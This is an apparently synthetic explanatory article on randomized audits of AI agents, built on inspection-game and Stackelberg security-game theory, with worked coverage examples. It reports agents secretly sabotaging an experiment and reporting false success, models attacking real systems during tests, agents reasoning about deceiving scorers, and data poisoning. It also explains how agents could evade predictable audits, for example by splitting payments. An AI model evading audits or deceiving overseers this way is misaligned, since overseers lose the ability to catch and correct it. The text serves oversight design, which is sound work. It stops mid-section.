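# Randomized audits of AI agents that may be adversarial: theory, field experience and experiments

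## Auditing AI agents with limited capacity: the basic concepts

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages or move money. Auditing an agent means examining one of its actions, or the record of that action, closely enough to establish whether the agent broke a rule. This takes a lot of work, so the overseer (the person, team or system that decides which actions to check) can audit only a small share of the agents' actions. Researchers studied which share to check, and how unpredictably to choose it, for arms-control inspectors, tax authorities and airport police long before there were AI agents to supervise. The theory of auditing agents borrows heavily from that research.

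A company might use AI agents to pay suppliers, deploy code to its live servers and export customer records to business partners. If the agents together take 10,000 actions a day and the staff have time to examine 100, the audit budget is 100 checks a day. If the staff spread these checks evenly, each action has a 1% chance of being audited, and that probability is the action's coverage. A violation is an action that the company has forbidden or would reject on examination, such as a payment to an invented supplier or a deployment that skips the required tests.

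The figures in the example are invented, but the arrangement is realistic. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey in which 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents either let some production changes through on automated checks alone or were preparing to do so within a year. The figure was 75% in July, and such a large drop in a month suggests that the survey is imprecise. Many firms are far more cautious than the company in the example. According to PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), 90% of retailers, 85% of construction firms and every wholesale firm limited their agents to looking things up.

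### Monitors, audits and human review

A monitor is an automatic check, often a second AI model, that runs on many actions and raises alerts. It needs few resources per action, so it can cover volumes that no human staff could read. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched 481 million transcripts and found four cases in which its models had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

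Monitoring at that scale introduces errors. A monitor can let a violation through (a false negative) or stop something harmless (a false positive), and reducing one rate tends to raise the other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for the monitor in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. On its own, it stopped 8.5% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones in a sample of 52 real cases. A slower second stage rereads whatever the first stage flagged and reasons before it decides. With both stages, false positives fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%.

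At those rates, if ten of the 10,000 daily actions are violations, the first stage alone would raise about 850 false alerts, more than eight times the audit budget. The two stages together would raise about 40 false alerts and eight true ones, which the staff can handle, but they would miss one or two violations a day. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, reach a similar conclusion about regulators. When people must review what an AI system flags and reviewers are scarce, the precision of the flags matters as much as the intensity of detection. Partial investment in monitoring can then congest the review process instead of deterring violations.

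Human review is harder to place because the phrase covers very different amounts of effort, starting with a person just clicking "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where the command in one permission prompt had been replaced with a plainly dangerous one. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic monitor blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The exact gap should be treated with some caution, because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers were not working on code they cared about. But ordinary users behave much the same way, approving 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the agent's plans, however, which suggests that people do scrutinise when they have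 something worth reading.

None of this measures an audit, since nobody asked the testers to investigate anything. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes a case that shows what such a review can find. Researchers there had an agent compare the speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The agent's figures fell within the accepted tolerance, so a check of the output alone would have passed them. The team had to reconstruct the procedure to find that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

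This kind of reconstruction is slow. Passi and Singh also cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. To audit that answer, an overseer would have had to read a 7,230-word log, about the length of a research paper. Reviewers must also stay vigilant, and Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that this becomes more expensive for an organisation as AI improves and errors become rarer.

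### Why a fixed rule fails

An agent can evade an audit rule that it can predict. Suppose the company examines every payment above $10,000, a rule that is simple to run and easy to defend to a board. An agent that predicts the rule and gains something from an improper payment will send two payments of $6,000 instead. If the company examines every hundredth action, the agent can count its actions and behave properly on each hundredth one. In both cases the staff spend the whole audit budget and find nothing. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) includes random assignment in its design for an audit scheduler because "predictable audits are equivalent to no audit for a gaming agent".

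Suppose that the staff instead draw their 100 actions at random. Any action might now be audited, though a single violation still has a 99% chance of escaping audit. If an agent commits fifty violations, the chance that at least one is audited rises to about 40% (1 − 0.99^50). The staff can still use judgement about where to look, by making some kinds of action more likely to be drawn than others. The rule that sets these probabilities is the audit policy. It might give data exports a coverage of 20% and small payments 0.1%.

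The agent may know that policy, but it must not know the audit draw, the random outcome that decides whether a particular action is audited. *Blindfold* (2026) stresses that random checks deter only if the agent cannot learn the draw before it acts. If the company's system writes "selected for review" into a file that the agent can read before acting, the agent can predict the audit as it could under a fixed rule.

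There is little direct evidence on whether AI models learn to dodge predictable checks. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small language models under two kinds of audit: one examined any output whose suspicion score passed a fixed threshold, and the other examined outputs at random. They then used a test from tax economics, based on the finding that taxpayers who can see a threshold bunch just below it. Under the fixed threshold, the band just below it contained 3.7% more outputs than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but its confidence interval includes zero. The models also did not escape the threshold on any large scale, as the share of outputs that triggered an audit rose over the training run.

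*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends using both alerts to start some audits and random sampling to catch agents that behave well only when they predict scrutiny.

### An audit as a game

Game theory makes the argument exact. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers that rank the outcomes for each player. An AI agent's payoffs need only describe which outcomes its behaviour tends towards, so they don't imply that it has feelings.

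The payoffs in the table below come from an abstract example by An and Tambe in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG)*, with the choices relabelled as an audit problem. Each cell lists the overseer's payoff first and the agent's second.

| | Agent violates | Agent complies |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer does not audit | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Overseer audits | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

On this reading, an audit lowers the overseer's payoff by 1 whatever it finds, and a violation lowers it by 2, a loss the audit comes too late to reverse. The agent gains 1 from an unaudited violation, nothing from an audited violation, and 2 from audited good work, perhaps in the form of wider permissions.

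A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. The agent's best response to an audit is to comply, and its best response to no audit is to violate. The overseer's best response is never to audit, since its payoff is 1 higher without an audit in either column. So if the two choose at the same time, the overseer does not audit, the agent violates, and the overseer gets 3. This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing only its own choice.

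The overseer can avoid this problem by moving first and committing to an audit policy, which means fixing it in advance and keeping to it, so that the agent responds to the policy. If the overseer commits to always auditing, the agent complies and the overseer's payoff rises to 4. The overseer can do better with a mixed strategy, a choice made at random according to fixed probabilities. If it audits half the time, the agent expects 0.5 from violating and 1 from complying, so it complies. The overseer then carries out only half as many audits and gets 4.5 on average. Half is not the best probability, and security-game models find the best ones for many kinds of action at once.

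A small change to the table shows that randomness matters even without commitment. Suppose an audit comes in time to stop the damage, so that auditing a violation gives the overseer 4 instead of the 2 in the table. Now no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the overseer never audits, the agent violates, which makes auditing worthwhile. If the overseer always audits, the agent complies, which makes auditing wasteful. In the only equilibrium, the overseer audits at random one time in three, the agent violates at random half the time, and the overseer averages 4. If the overseer instead commits to auditing at random half the time, the agent always complies and the overseer averages 4.5.

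The commitment is hard to keep. Once the agent complies, every audit comes back clean but still costs 1, so a busy manager will be tempted to skip a few. People also fall into patterns when they make schedules by hand, which An and Tambe list among the weaknesses that randomized scheduling software was meant to fix. A program that draws from fixed probabilities avoids both problems, as long as nobody overrides it.

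Some oversight games assume a less hostile agent. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes one in which the agent chooses between acting alone and asking, while the human chooses between trusting and overseeing. An agent that asks when it is unsure helps the overseer select which actions to check, but only if it asks honestly.

### What a penalty means for an AI system

The agent's zero in the bottom row stands for a penalty. With people, this clearly means something like a fine or dismissal, but for AI systems "penalty" covers several mechanisms that work in different ways.

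The most literal version is lower reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a training method that makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, the developer can audit a sample of outputs and reduce the score of the bad ones. Wang and colleagues did this with an explicit fine. An output that escapes audit keeps the score from a cheap automatic grader. An audited output receives

R = g − F · max(0, ρ − τ),

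where g is the score from a more trustworthy grader, ρ is the amount by which the cheap grader overrated the output, τ is a tolerance and F sets the size of the fine. With F at 20, an output whose overrating exceeds the tolerance by half a point loses ten points. A penalty like this needs no foresight in the model. Training simply makes the fined behaviour rarer, if the audits catch enough of it.

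After training, the usual consequence is rejected work. Anthropic explains that when the Claude Code monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and hands over to a person, or ends the process if no person is there. A more severe consequence is loss of access. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* proposes a running account for each agent, with a budget and a level of authority that periodic reviews raise or lower. The system would put the current state of that account into the agent's context before each task. The most severe consequence is that the overseer withdraws the model from use.

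These measures may not deter an AI agent. Demotion influences an agent's next action only if the agent considers its future authority when it chooses, and it may not. Kolt (2026), writing on agency law, argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not be effective for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. This objection applies more to deterrence than to detection, because blocking an improper payment saves the money even if the agent learns nothing from it.

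### Who the adversary may be

An agent can break a rule for ordinary reasons. Anthropic lists four causes: the agent is overeager and exceeds what the user authorised, it makes an honest mistake, someone hijacks it with instructions hidden in a web page or file, or it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic had not seen an agent break a rule to pursue its own goal in practice when it published the list.

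Simulations have since produced examples. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed each model in a fictional AI laboratory whose team was about to run an experiment that the model had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the work in 11 of 20 runs, in one case replacing the key data with zeros and reporting a routine success. One other model made a single covert change, and the remaining ten made none in 200 runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would provoke such behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

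Corner-cutting has happened outside simulations. In the four internet cases, the test operators had told the models they were in a simulation, but the models attacked real systems while trying to complete the exercise. Anthropic judged those actions misaligned but narrow, because the models kept to the task and never tried to conceal what they had done. Concealment still cannot be ruled out in general. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents given impossible tasks reasoned about how an automated scorer would check their work and how to deceive it.

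The adversary may also be the person giving the instructions. In another of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, a company founder had GPT-5.5 send investors a figure that left out a $35,000 payment to himself, and later had it remove the payment from the accounts. The model had no scheme of its own, but an audit of the spreadsheet would look the same if it had.

Overseers therefore often plan for an agent that knows the audit policy and exploits its weakest point. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, call this assumption a "conservative design principle". Their adversaries include malicious people, misaligned contributors and worst-case failure. They concede that full knowledge of the policy is unrealistic, but a policy that survives partial leaks will probably hold up in milder conditions. Overseers can plan this way without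 believing the agent is hostile, just as a bank can count its tellers' drawers without accusing them of theft. However, honest mistakes do not move to wherever coverage is thin, so an overseer who prepares only for a cunning opponent may leave too few audits for the places where mistakes are common.

### Kinds of evidence

Game theory can show which audit policy is best under stated assumptions and how much the overseer loses when one of those assumptions fails, but it cannot show that an AI model has the assumed payoffs. Experiments with people who may face inspection show how far their choices depart from best responses, but the results may not carry over to AI models. Patrol and inspection systems in the field, such as the random checkpoints that Los Angeles airport has run since 2007, can show whether an organisation can keep to a random schedule for years. They provide less evidence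 about deterrence, because attacks on airports are rare with or without the schedule. Experiments that audit AI models provide the most direct evidence, although many use small models or staged scenarios that a model may recognise as a test. Company records show how much review of AI agents takes place and what it catches, but they don't include violations that nobody audited.

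## Theory: how to divide a fixed number of audits

### The inspection game

Game theorists began studying the audit problem in the 1960s to work out how to verify arms-control and disarmament treaties. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the field that grew out of that work. Its models now also cover tax auditing, fare evasion and pollution (von Stengel, *Recursive Inspection Games*, 2014). The simplest model is a game between an inspector, here the overseer, and a party that could gain from breaking a rule, here the agent.

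*Lecture Note 16* (Kroer, 2022) gives a numerical version. The table below relabels the choices, and each cell lists the overseer's payoff first and the agent's second.

| | Agent violates | Agent complies |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer audits | −6, −9 | −1, 0 |
| Overseer does not audit | −10, 1 | 0, 0 |

One way to read these numbers is that an audit lowers the overseer's payoff by 1, and a violation does damage of 10, which an audit reduces to 5. The agent gains 1 from a violation but receives a penalty of 10 if an audit catches it, for a net payoff of −9.

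Each side again has to randomize, with a probability that makes the other side's two options equally good. Suppose the overseer audits with probability y. The agent's expected payoff is (1 − y) × 1 + y × (−9), or 1 − 10y, if it violates and 0 if it complies. These are equal when y is 0.1. Suppose the agent violates with probability x. The overseer's expected payoff is −6x − (1 − x), or −1 − 5x, if it audits and −10x if it doesn't. These are equal when x is 0.2. In equilibrium, the overseer audits 10% of the time and the agent violates 20% of the time. The average payoff is −2 for the overseer and 0 for the agent.

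Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, derive the general result. Let g be the agent's gain from a violation, p the penalty, k the cost of an audit and r the overseer's benefit from catching a violation. Then

audit rate = g / p

violation rate = k / r.

In Kroer's game g is 1, p is 10, k is 1 and r is 5, the damage that an audit prevents.

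### The paradox of penalties

Raising the penalty lowers the audit rate but not the violation rate, whose formula does not include the penalty. If the overseer doubles the penalty in Kroer's game to 20, the audit rate falls from 10% to 5%, but the agent still violates 20% of the time and the overseer still averages −2.

Doubling the penalty does not change the long-run violation rate because the overseer responds by auditing less. At first, violating is no longer worth the risk, so the agent complies more. Audits then find fewer violations, and because each audit has a cost, the overseer carries out fewer of them. This continues until violating is worth the risk again and the violation rate returns to its original level. Only a change in the overseer's own payoffs can change that rate. If audits cost 0.5 instead of 1, the violation rate halves to 10%, because it is now worth auditing at a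 lower level of suspicion. For an overseer who decides afresh each day whether to audit, lower audit costs therefore reduce violations more than harsher penalties do.

According to Ishikawa and Fontanari, the best-known use of the game is the political scientist George Tsebelis's argument against what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. This is the mistake of treating an opponent as a fixed risk, like the weather, when the opponent's behaviour depends on one's own.

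The same equilibrium appears in AI training. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models one AI system that produces answers and a second that decides whether to send each answer for a costly check. Both learn from rewards. In equilibrium, the share of good answers depends only on the auditing system's rewards and costs, so a harsher punishment for bad answers lowers the rate of checking without changing that share. The paper's remedy is a third program that keeps changing both systems' rewards during training. On programming tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this cut hallucinations (plausible but wrong answers) by up to 52%.

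Agarwal and colleagues also point out that learners do not necessarily settle at the equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari find the same in a model of inspectors and citizens who copy their more successful peers. In very large populations, the rates of crime and inspection cycle around the equilibrium forever. In small ones, chance eventually eliminates one behaviour or the other. Crime is more likely to disappear if the penalty is either high or only just above the gain from crime, and penalties in between work worst. Penalties therefore matter in small populations, but this result depends on citizens and inspectors imitating their peers and on an extinct behaviour never returning. When inspectors are very rare compared with citizens, as auditors usually are compared with agent actions, the size of the penalty again stops mattering.

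### What commitment changes

The paradox arises because the overseer is free to audit less when audits find no violations. If the overseer in Kroer's game instead commits to auditing 10% of the time, the same rate as before, the agent is indifferent between complying and violating. If it complies, violations fall from 20% to zero and the overseer's average payoff rises from −2 to −0.1. To avoid relying on an indifferent agent, the overseer can commit to auditing 11% of the time. The agent then strictly prefers to comply, and the overseer's average payoff is −0.11.

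von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that the advantage is general. The payoffs a player can get by committing first to a mixed strategy are at least as high as those in the equilibria of the game without commitment. Kroer gives a short proof for the case in which an indifferent agent does what suits the overseer. The overseer can always commit to the probabilities it would have used anyway. The agent's old reply is still one of its best replies, and it would switch to another only if the overseer did at least as well from it.

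The theorem has two limits. Committing to a fixed choice can hurt, since an opponent who hears "rock" announced before a game of rock-paper-scissors can play paper. Commitment also gains nothing in a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is always the other's gain. Audit problems are rarely zero-sum, since the agent does not gain the staff time that an audit uses.

The problem is more complicated when the overseer must spread audits over time. In Melvin Dresher's original model, which von Stengel generalizes, the overseer has a fixed number of audits and the agent sees each one as it happens. For example, the overseer might have one audit for a five-day week in which the agent wants to violate once. The agent gains 1 if the violation succeeds and loses 1 if it is caught, and the overseer's payoffs are the reverse. The overseer's best strategy is to audit on Monday with probability 1/6. If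 the audit is still unused, the probability rises to 1/5 on Tuesday, 1/4 on Wednesday, 1/3 on Thursday and 1 on Friday.

Against this schedule the agent expects 2/3 whether it violates on Monday or waits. If it waits, there is a two-in-three chance that the audit happens before Friday, and the agent can then violate safely. In Michael Maschler's later version of the game, the overseer can commit to such a schedule, using what von Stengel describes as a "roulette wheel" whose probabilities the other side can verify. The agent then complies as long as an audit remains, which helps an overseer who is harmed even by violations it catches. The agent still violates once the audit has been used.

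An overseer could avoid that problem by auditing each day independently with a probability of 20%. No day would be certain to go unaudited, and the agent's expected gain from a violation would fall to 0.6. However, the workload would be uneven, with no audit in about a third of weeks and two or more in about a quarter.

In von Stengel's extension, the agent can violate several times, with a different reward each time. The motivating case is a thief of nuclear material, for whom the consignment that completes a bomb is worth most. An agent that copies a customer database one table at a time would pose a similar problem. The overseer's best schedule does not depend on how many violations the agent plans or what each is worth. This helps because an overseer does not usually know how many violations it has already missed.

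An overseer who can repair the damage loses useful flexibility by committing to an audit policy in advance. *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, by Leshem and Tabbach, compares an enforcer who moves first with one who waits and fits enforcement to the violations that occur. The better approach depends on how strongly each side responds to changes in the other's behaviour. A company that can roll back a bad deployment in minutes has more reason to stay flexible than one whose agents send money abroad, which is harder to reverse.

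Commitment is not always necessary. In Achim and Knoepfle (2024), only the agent can see whether it is complying, and it reports to a principal who cannot commit. The principal can still get full effort and truthful reports through inspections, fines and the value of a continuing relationship. This would probably work poorly for an AI agent that keeps no memory between sessions, because it may have no relationship to protect.

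### Severe penalties in place of frequent audits

Once the overseer can commit, the penalty regains its ordinary role. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the probability of detection and the severity of punishment. Agarwal and colleagues begin from this idea. If y is the audit rate, the agent complies when

y × p ≥ g.

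Only the product of y and p matters, so the overseer can lower one by raising the other. With a gain of 1, the overseer must audit 10% of the time if the penalty is 10, 1% if it is 100 and 0.1% if it is 1,000. Since audits cost money and a threat costs almost nothing until someone has to carry it out, the cheapest policy seems to be a very low audit rate with a very large penalty.

There are good reasons not to go that far with AI agents. Penalties are limited, because an overseer can do little worse to a model than withdraw it from use. An agent that faces the maximum penalty for a small violation also has no reason to stop at a small one. Finally, each mistaken penalty does more damage, although mistakes become rarer as the audit rate falls, so the average harm to a compliant agent need not rise.

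A rare, enormous penalty is also a poor way to train a model. At an audit rate of 0.1%, a batch of 500 outputs would contain no audited output about 60% of the time, and the model would learn nothing about the penalty from that batch. Unlike a person, a model that learns only from its rewards cannot respond to a threat that no one has ever carried out.

### The security game

The inspection game has a single kind of action, so the only decision is how often to audit. An overseer with a fixed budget must also decide where to audit, and a Stackelberg security game models that decision. A defender commits to a probability of covering each of several targets, and an attacker who knows those probabilities chooses which target to attack. *Game Theory for Security*, by Tambe, Jain and colleagues, describes the versions that airports, air marshals and the US Coast Guard have used to plan patrols.

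*Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives the standard formal model. There are n targets, which in an audit problem could be n classes of agent action, and m resources, which are the audits available per period. If the agent commits a violation at target t, its payoff is A_c(t) if an audit covers the target and A_u(t) if not, and the overseer's payoff is O_c(t) or O_u(t) respectively. The overseer's policy is a coverage vector c_1, …, c_n, where c_t is the probability that an audit covers target t and the probabilities add up to no more than m.

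The agent's expected payoff from a violation at target t is

A(t) = c_t × A_c(t) + (1 − c_t) × A_u(t),

and the overseer's expected payoff O(t) has the same form. The targets that tie for the highest A(t) make up the attack set. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium is a coverage vector and a rule for the agent's reply that meet three conditions. The agent always chooses from the attack set, it breaks ties in the overseer's favour, and no other coverage vector would give the overseer more.

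Tambe and colleagues report that every deployed system they describe uses the assumption about ties, even though it looks generous. One reason is technical, since there may be no best policy if ties go against the overseer. In Kroer's game, the overseer would then have to audit slightly more than 10% of the time, and whatever rate it chose, one closer to 10% would be better. The other reason is that a small change in coverage can usually make the agent strictly prefer the target that suits the overseer.

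The model also assumes that the payoffs depend only on which target the agent chose and whether an audit covered it, not on what happened at the other targets. With 100 targets and 10 audits, there are about 17 trillion ways to assign the audits, but under this assumption the overseer needs only 100 probabilities to describe its policy and 400 payoffs to evaluate it.

Kroer lists three objections to such models: the attacker may not observe the policy perfectly, the defender may not know the attacker's payoffs, and the attacker may not be perfectly rational.

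### Computing the best coverage

The difficulty in finding the best coverage is that the agent's choice depends on the coverage and the overseer's payoff depends on the agent's choice. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm's solution for Stackelberg games in general was to guess the agent's choice and check the guess. For each target t* in turn, the overseer looks for the coverage that is best if the agent violates at t*, subject to the agent having no better option:

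maximize O(t*)

subject to A(t) ≤ A(t*) for every target t,

0 ≤ c_t ≤ 1 for every t, and c_1 + … + c_n ≤ m.

This is a linear program, an optimization problem in which the objective and all the constraints are straight-line functions of the unknowns. Standard software solves even large linear programs quickly. The overseer solves one program per target and keeps the coverage from the program with the highest result. Some programs have no solution, because no coverage possible with the available audits would make that target the agent's best choice. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, by Conitzer and Korzhyk, shows how to merge the separate programs into one for Stackelberg games in general.

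Kiekintveld and colleagues put all the guesses about where the agent will violate into a single program called ERASER. Each target has a variable that must be 0 or 1, and only the target where the agent violates gets a 1. The program switches off the payoff constraints that do not apply to that target. On random games with 20 targets and five resources, ERASER took 0.002 seconds, while the best earlier solver took an average of 4.68 minutes because it listed every possible assignment of resources.

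Their faster method, ORIGAMI, needs no optimization software. It works when, whichever target is attacked, the overseer prefers it covered and the agent prefers it uncovered, which is a natural assumption for audits. The procedure is as follows.

1. Rank the targets by what an unaudited violation there is worth to the agent, and start with the most valuable.
2. Raise coverage of that target until a violation there is worth no more to the agent than an unaudited violation at the next target on the list.
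3. Add the next target to the group, and raise coverage of the whole group together so that all its members remain equally attractive.
4. Continue until the budget runs out or some target in the group reaches full coverage.

The resulting allocation is optimal for two reasons. An audit of a target outside the attack set is wasted, because the agent would not attack that target anyway. Within the attack set, once all audits are allocated, covering one target more means covering another less, and the agent would then prefer to attack the target that lost coverage.

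### A worked example

Suppose each period includes one payment, one code deployment and one data export. If the agent commits a violation that is not audited, it gains 10 at the payment, 6 at the deployment or 3 at the export, and the overseer loses the same amount. If the violation is audited, the agent loses 10 and the overseer loses nothing. The agent can commit at most one violation per period, or abstain and gain 0. The overseer can run an average of 0.8 audits per period, or four every five periods.

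The agent's expected gains are 10 − 20c for the payment, 6 − 16c for the deployment and 3 − 13c for the export, where c is the coverage of that action. ORIGAMI starts with the payment and raises its coverage to 0.2, which lowers its value to 6, the same as an unaudited deployment. It then raises the coverage of both until each is worth 3, the same as an unaudited export. This requires coverage of 0.35 for the payment and 0.1875 for the deployment, which uses 0.5375 of the overseer's 0.8 audits. ORIGAMI divides the remaining 0.2625 among all three actions in the proportions that keep their values equal.

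The final coverage is about 0.42 for the payment, 0.27 for the deployment and 0.11 for the export, and the agent gains 1.61 whichever it picks. The overseer's average loss, however, is 2.68 if the agent picks the export, 4.36 for the deployment and 5.81 for the payment. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the agent picks the export, which is the best of the three for the overseer.

The overseer can give the agent a reason to make that choice by moving one percentage point of coverage from the export to the other two actions. The agent then strictly prefers the export, and the overseer's loss rises only to 2.71. This works only if the overseer knows the agent's payoffs quite precisely.

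Simpler rules give mixed results. Equal coverage of about 0.27 each leaves the payment worth 4.67 to the agent, and the overseer loses 7.33. If the overseer puts all 0.8 audits on the payment, the agent switches to the unaudited deployment and the overseer loses 6. Coverage in proportion to the amounts at stake does much better: the agent chooses the deployment and gains 1.96, and the overseer loses 4.48. The overseer would lose less under the optimal allocation if the agent broke ties in the overseer's favour, but more if it broke them the other way. An overseer who distrusts the model's assumptions might therefore reasonably use the proportional rule.

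The same calculation shows how the loss changes with the budget. The two right-hand columns give the overseer's loss if the agent breaks ties in the overseer's favour and if it breaks them against the overseer.

| Audits per period | Payment coverage | Deployment coverage | Export coverage | Agent's gain | Loss, good tie | Loss, bad tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
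| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 1.61 | 2.68 | 5.81 |
| 1.106 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Full deterrence needs about 1.11 audits per period, far fewer than the three that would cover every action. At exactly the threshold in the last row, the agent is still indifferent between abstaining and violating, but slightly more coverage makes it prefer to abstain. The last 0.3 audits take the overseer from a loss of at least 2.68 in every period to no loss, so an overseer just short of the threshold should try hard to fund them.

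Deterrence depends on the penalty as well as the budget. If the penalty for an audited violation were 20 instead of 10, full deterrence would need only 0.69 audits, which is within the overseer's budget. This is Becker's tradeoff between the penalty and the probability of detection, applied to a game with several targets. If the penalty were zero, so that an audit only blocked the violation, the agent would gain from trying unless every action was audited. With the current budget, the best coverage would be 0.55 for the payment, 0.25 for the deployment and none for the export, and the overseer would lose 4.5. An overseer who doubts that penalties influence an AI agent should assume a penalty of zero when planning audits.

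### From coverage to actual audits

A coverage vector gives the probability of auditing each action, so the program has to draw at random to produce the list of actions that staff will examine. In the example, one draw per period is enough. The program picks the payment with probability 0.42, the deployment with 0.27, the export with 0.11 and no action with 0.20.

With several audits per period, the program must draw combinations of actions. Suppose there are two audits, and the coverage is 0.8 for a payment, 0.7 for a deployment and 0.5 for an export. Drawing separately for each action would produce two audits on average, but would require three audits 28% of the time. The program can instead draw pairs, choosing the payment and deployment with probability 0.5, the payment and export with 0.3, and the deployment and export with 0.2. This gives each action the right coverage with exactly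 two audits every period. Kroer explains that the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees such a combination whenever each audit covers one target, even if the auditors have different skills, so that an accountant checks only payments and an engineer only deployments.

The guarantee fails when one audit covers several targets. Kiekintveld and colleagues give an example with three targets and one patrol, which can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 2 and 3. No schedule can cover targets 1 and 3 with 50% probability each and leave target 2 uncovered, although one patrol seems enough for those probabilities. In general, finding the best policy under such constraints is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The same problem could well affect audits of AI agents, because a reviewer who reads the log of a whole session examines every payment, deployment and export in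 it.

### Security games for AI oversight

In 2026 Kim and colleagues proposed applying security games to three stages in the life of a large language model. Their paper, which appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas, offers a research agenda without experiments, so its value depends on how well security games fit each stage.

The earliest stage is training data. Developers often pay people to compare a model's answers and then train the model on their preferences, so a dishonest annotator can corrupt the result. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that poisoning 1–5% of the preference data can shift a model's outputs, and that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough in the much larger text collections used for initial training. Developers usually rely on fixed filters, which an attacker can learn to evade. Kim and colleagues instead propose a game in which the attacker chooses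 which data to corrupt and the developer commits to a random policy for rechecking samples, with higher rates for those that influence the model most. In an earlier version of the paper, they point out that the attacker has to act before the audit, which gives the developer a chance to find the corrupted samples.

The theory fits well here, since annotators are people with motives and the audits resemble ordinary inspections. Setting the payoffs is the hard part, because the developer must estimate from noisy data how much harm each corrupted sample would cause in the finished model, while annotators may collude and the data may drift over time. Kim and colleagues also want to know what an audit policy can guarantee against attackers who are weaker than the theory assumes, or who see only part of the policy.

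At the evaluation stage, the targets are fields of use such as coding, medicine and law, and the resources are reviewers, who may be human experts or weaker models. Coding errors may be common but minor, while medical errors are rarer and more harmful. Solving the game determines how much reviewer effort each field gets, and the reviewers then test the model by their usual methods. The adversary can be someone who exploits the fields with the least review, or it can represent uncertainty about where failures will occur.

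This application raises more problems. Payoffs should reflect rare disasters as well as average error, but there is little data on such disasters. Human experts, weaker models and automated tests each miss different things, and no existing security game includes all three. Many tasks are chains of steps, so it is unclear what counts as one target. There are also few records of real attacks from which to learn how attackers choose targets.

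In the proposal for deployment, the defender is a company that must decide which of several models, differing in cost and reliability, handles each task. It expects failures or malicious prompts wherever it uses the weaker models. This problem is quite different from auditing because the scarce resource is a capable model rather than a check. The company would also have to solve the game in real time and over many stages, learn each model's weaknesses along the way, and handle an open-ended range of tasks whose payoffs could change quickly.

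In all three cases, Kim and colleagues place agency in people and institutions "rather than attributing agency to the AI model itself". An overseer who treats the AI agent as the attacker therefore goes beyond their paper. Agarwal and colleagues do treat the agent this way, but in a narrow sense. They say a model has an incentive towards some behaviour only when its training makes that behaviour more likely.

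A developer has a clear advantage over an airport, which cannot repeatedly test how the same terrorist responds to different patrol schedules. The developer can run the same model through the same task a thousand times under different audit policies. It could then estimate how the model responds to coverage instead of guessing the payoffs. This assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in deployment.

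It also makes the assumption that the attacker chooses one target less realistic. Security games suit a terrorist cell that can mount a single attack. A company may run many copies of one AI model at once, and if a violation is worthwhile for one copy, it probably is for the others too. In the worked example, the best coverage leaves each of the three violations worth 1.61 to the agent. If three copies each commit a different one in the same period, the overseer's expected loss is 12.84, nearly five times the 2.68 expected at equilibrium.

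## Theory: audits that start from alerts and involve several agents

In the basic security game, the overseer knows nothing about an individual action before deciding whether to audit it. With a monitor in place, the overseer mainly chooses which alerts to audit, and most alerts are false.

### Why most alerts are false

Neither a monitor's false positive rate (the share of harmless actions that it flags) nor its false negative rate (the share of violations that it misses) gives the share of alerts that are true, because that also depends on how common violations are. If v is the share of actions that are violations, α the false positive rate and β the false negative rate, then

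share of alerts that are true = v(1 − β) / [v(1 − β) + (1 − v)α].

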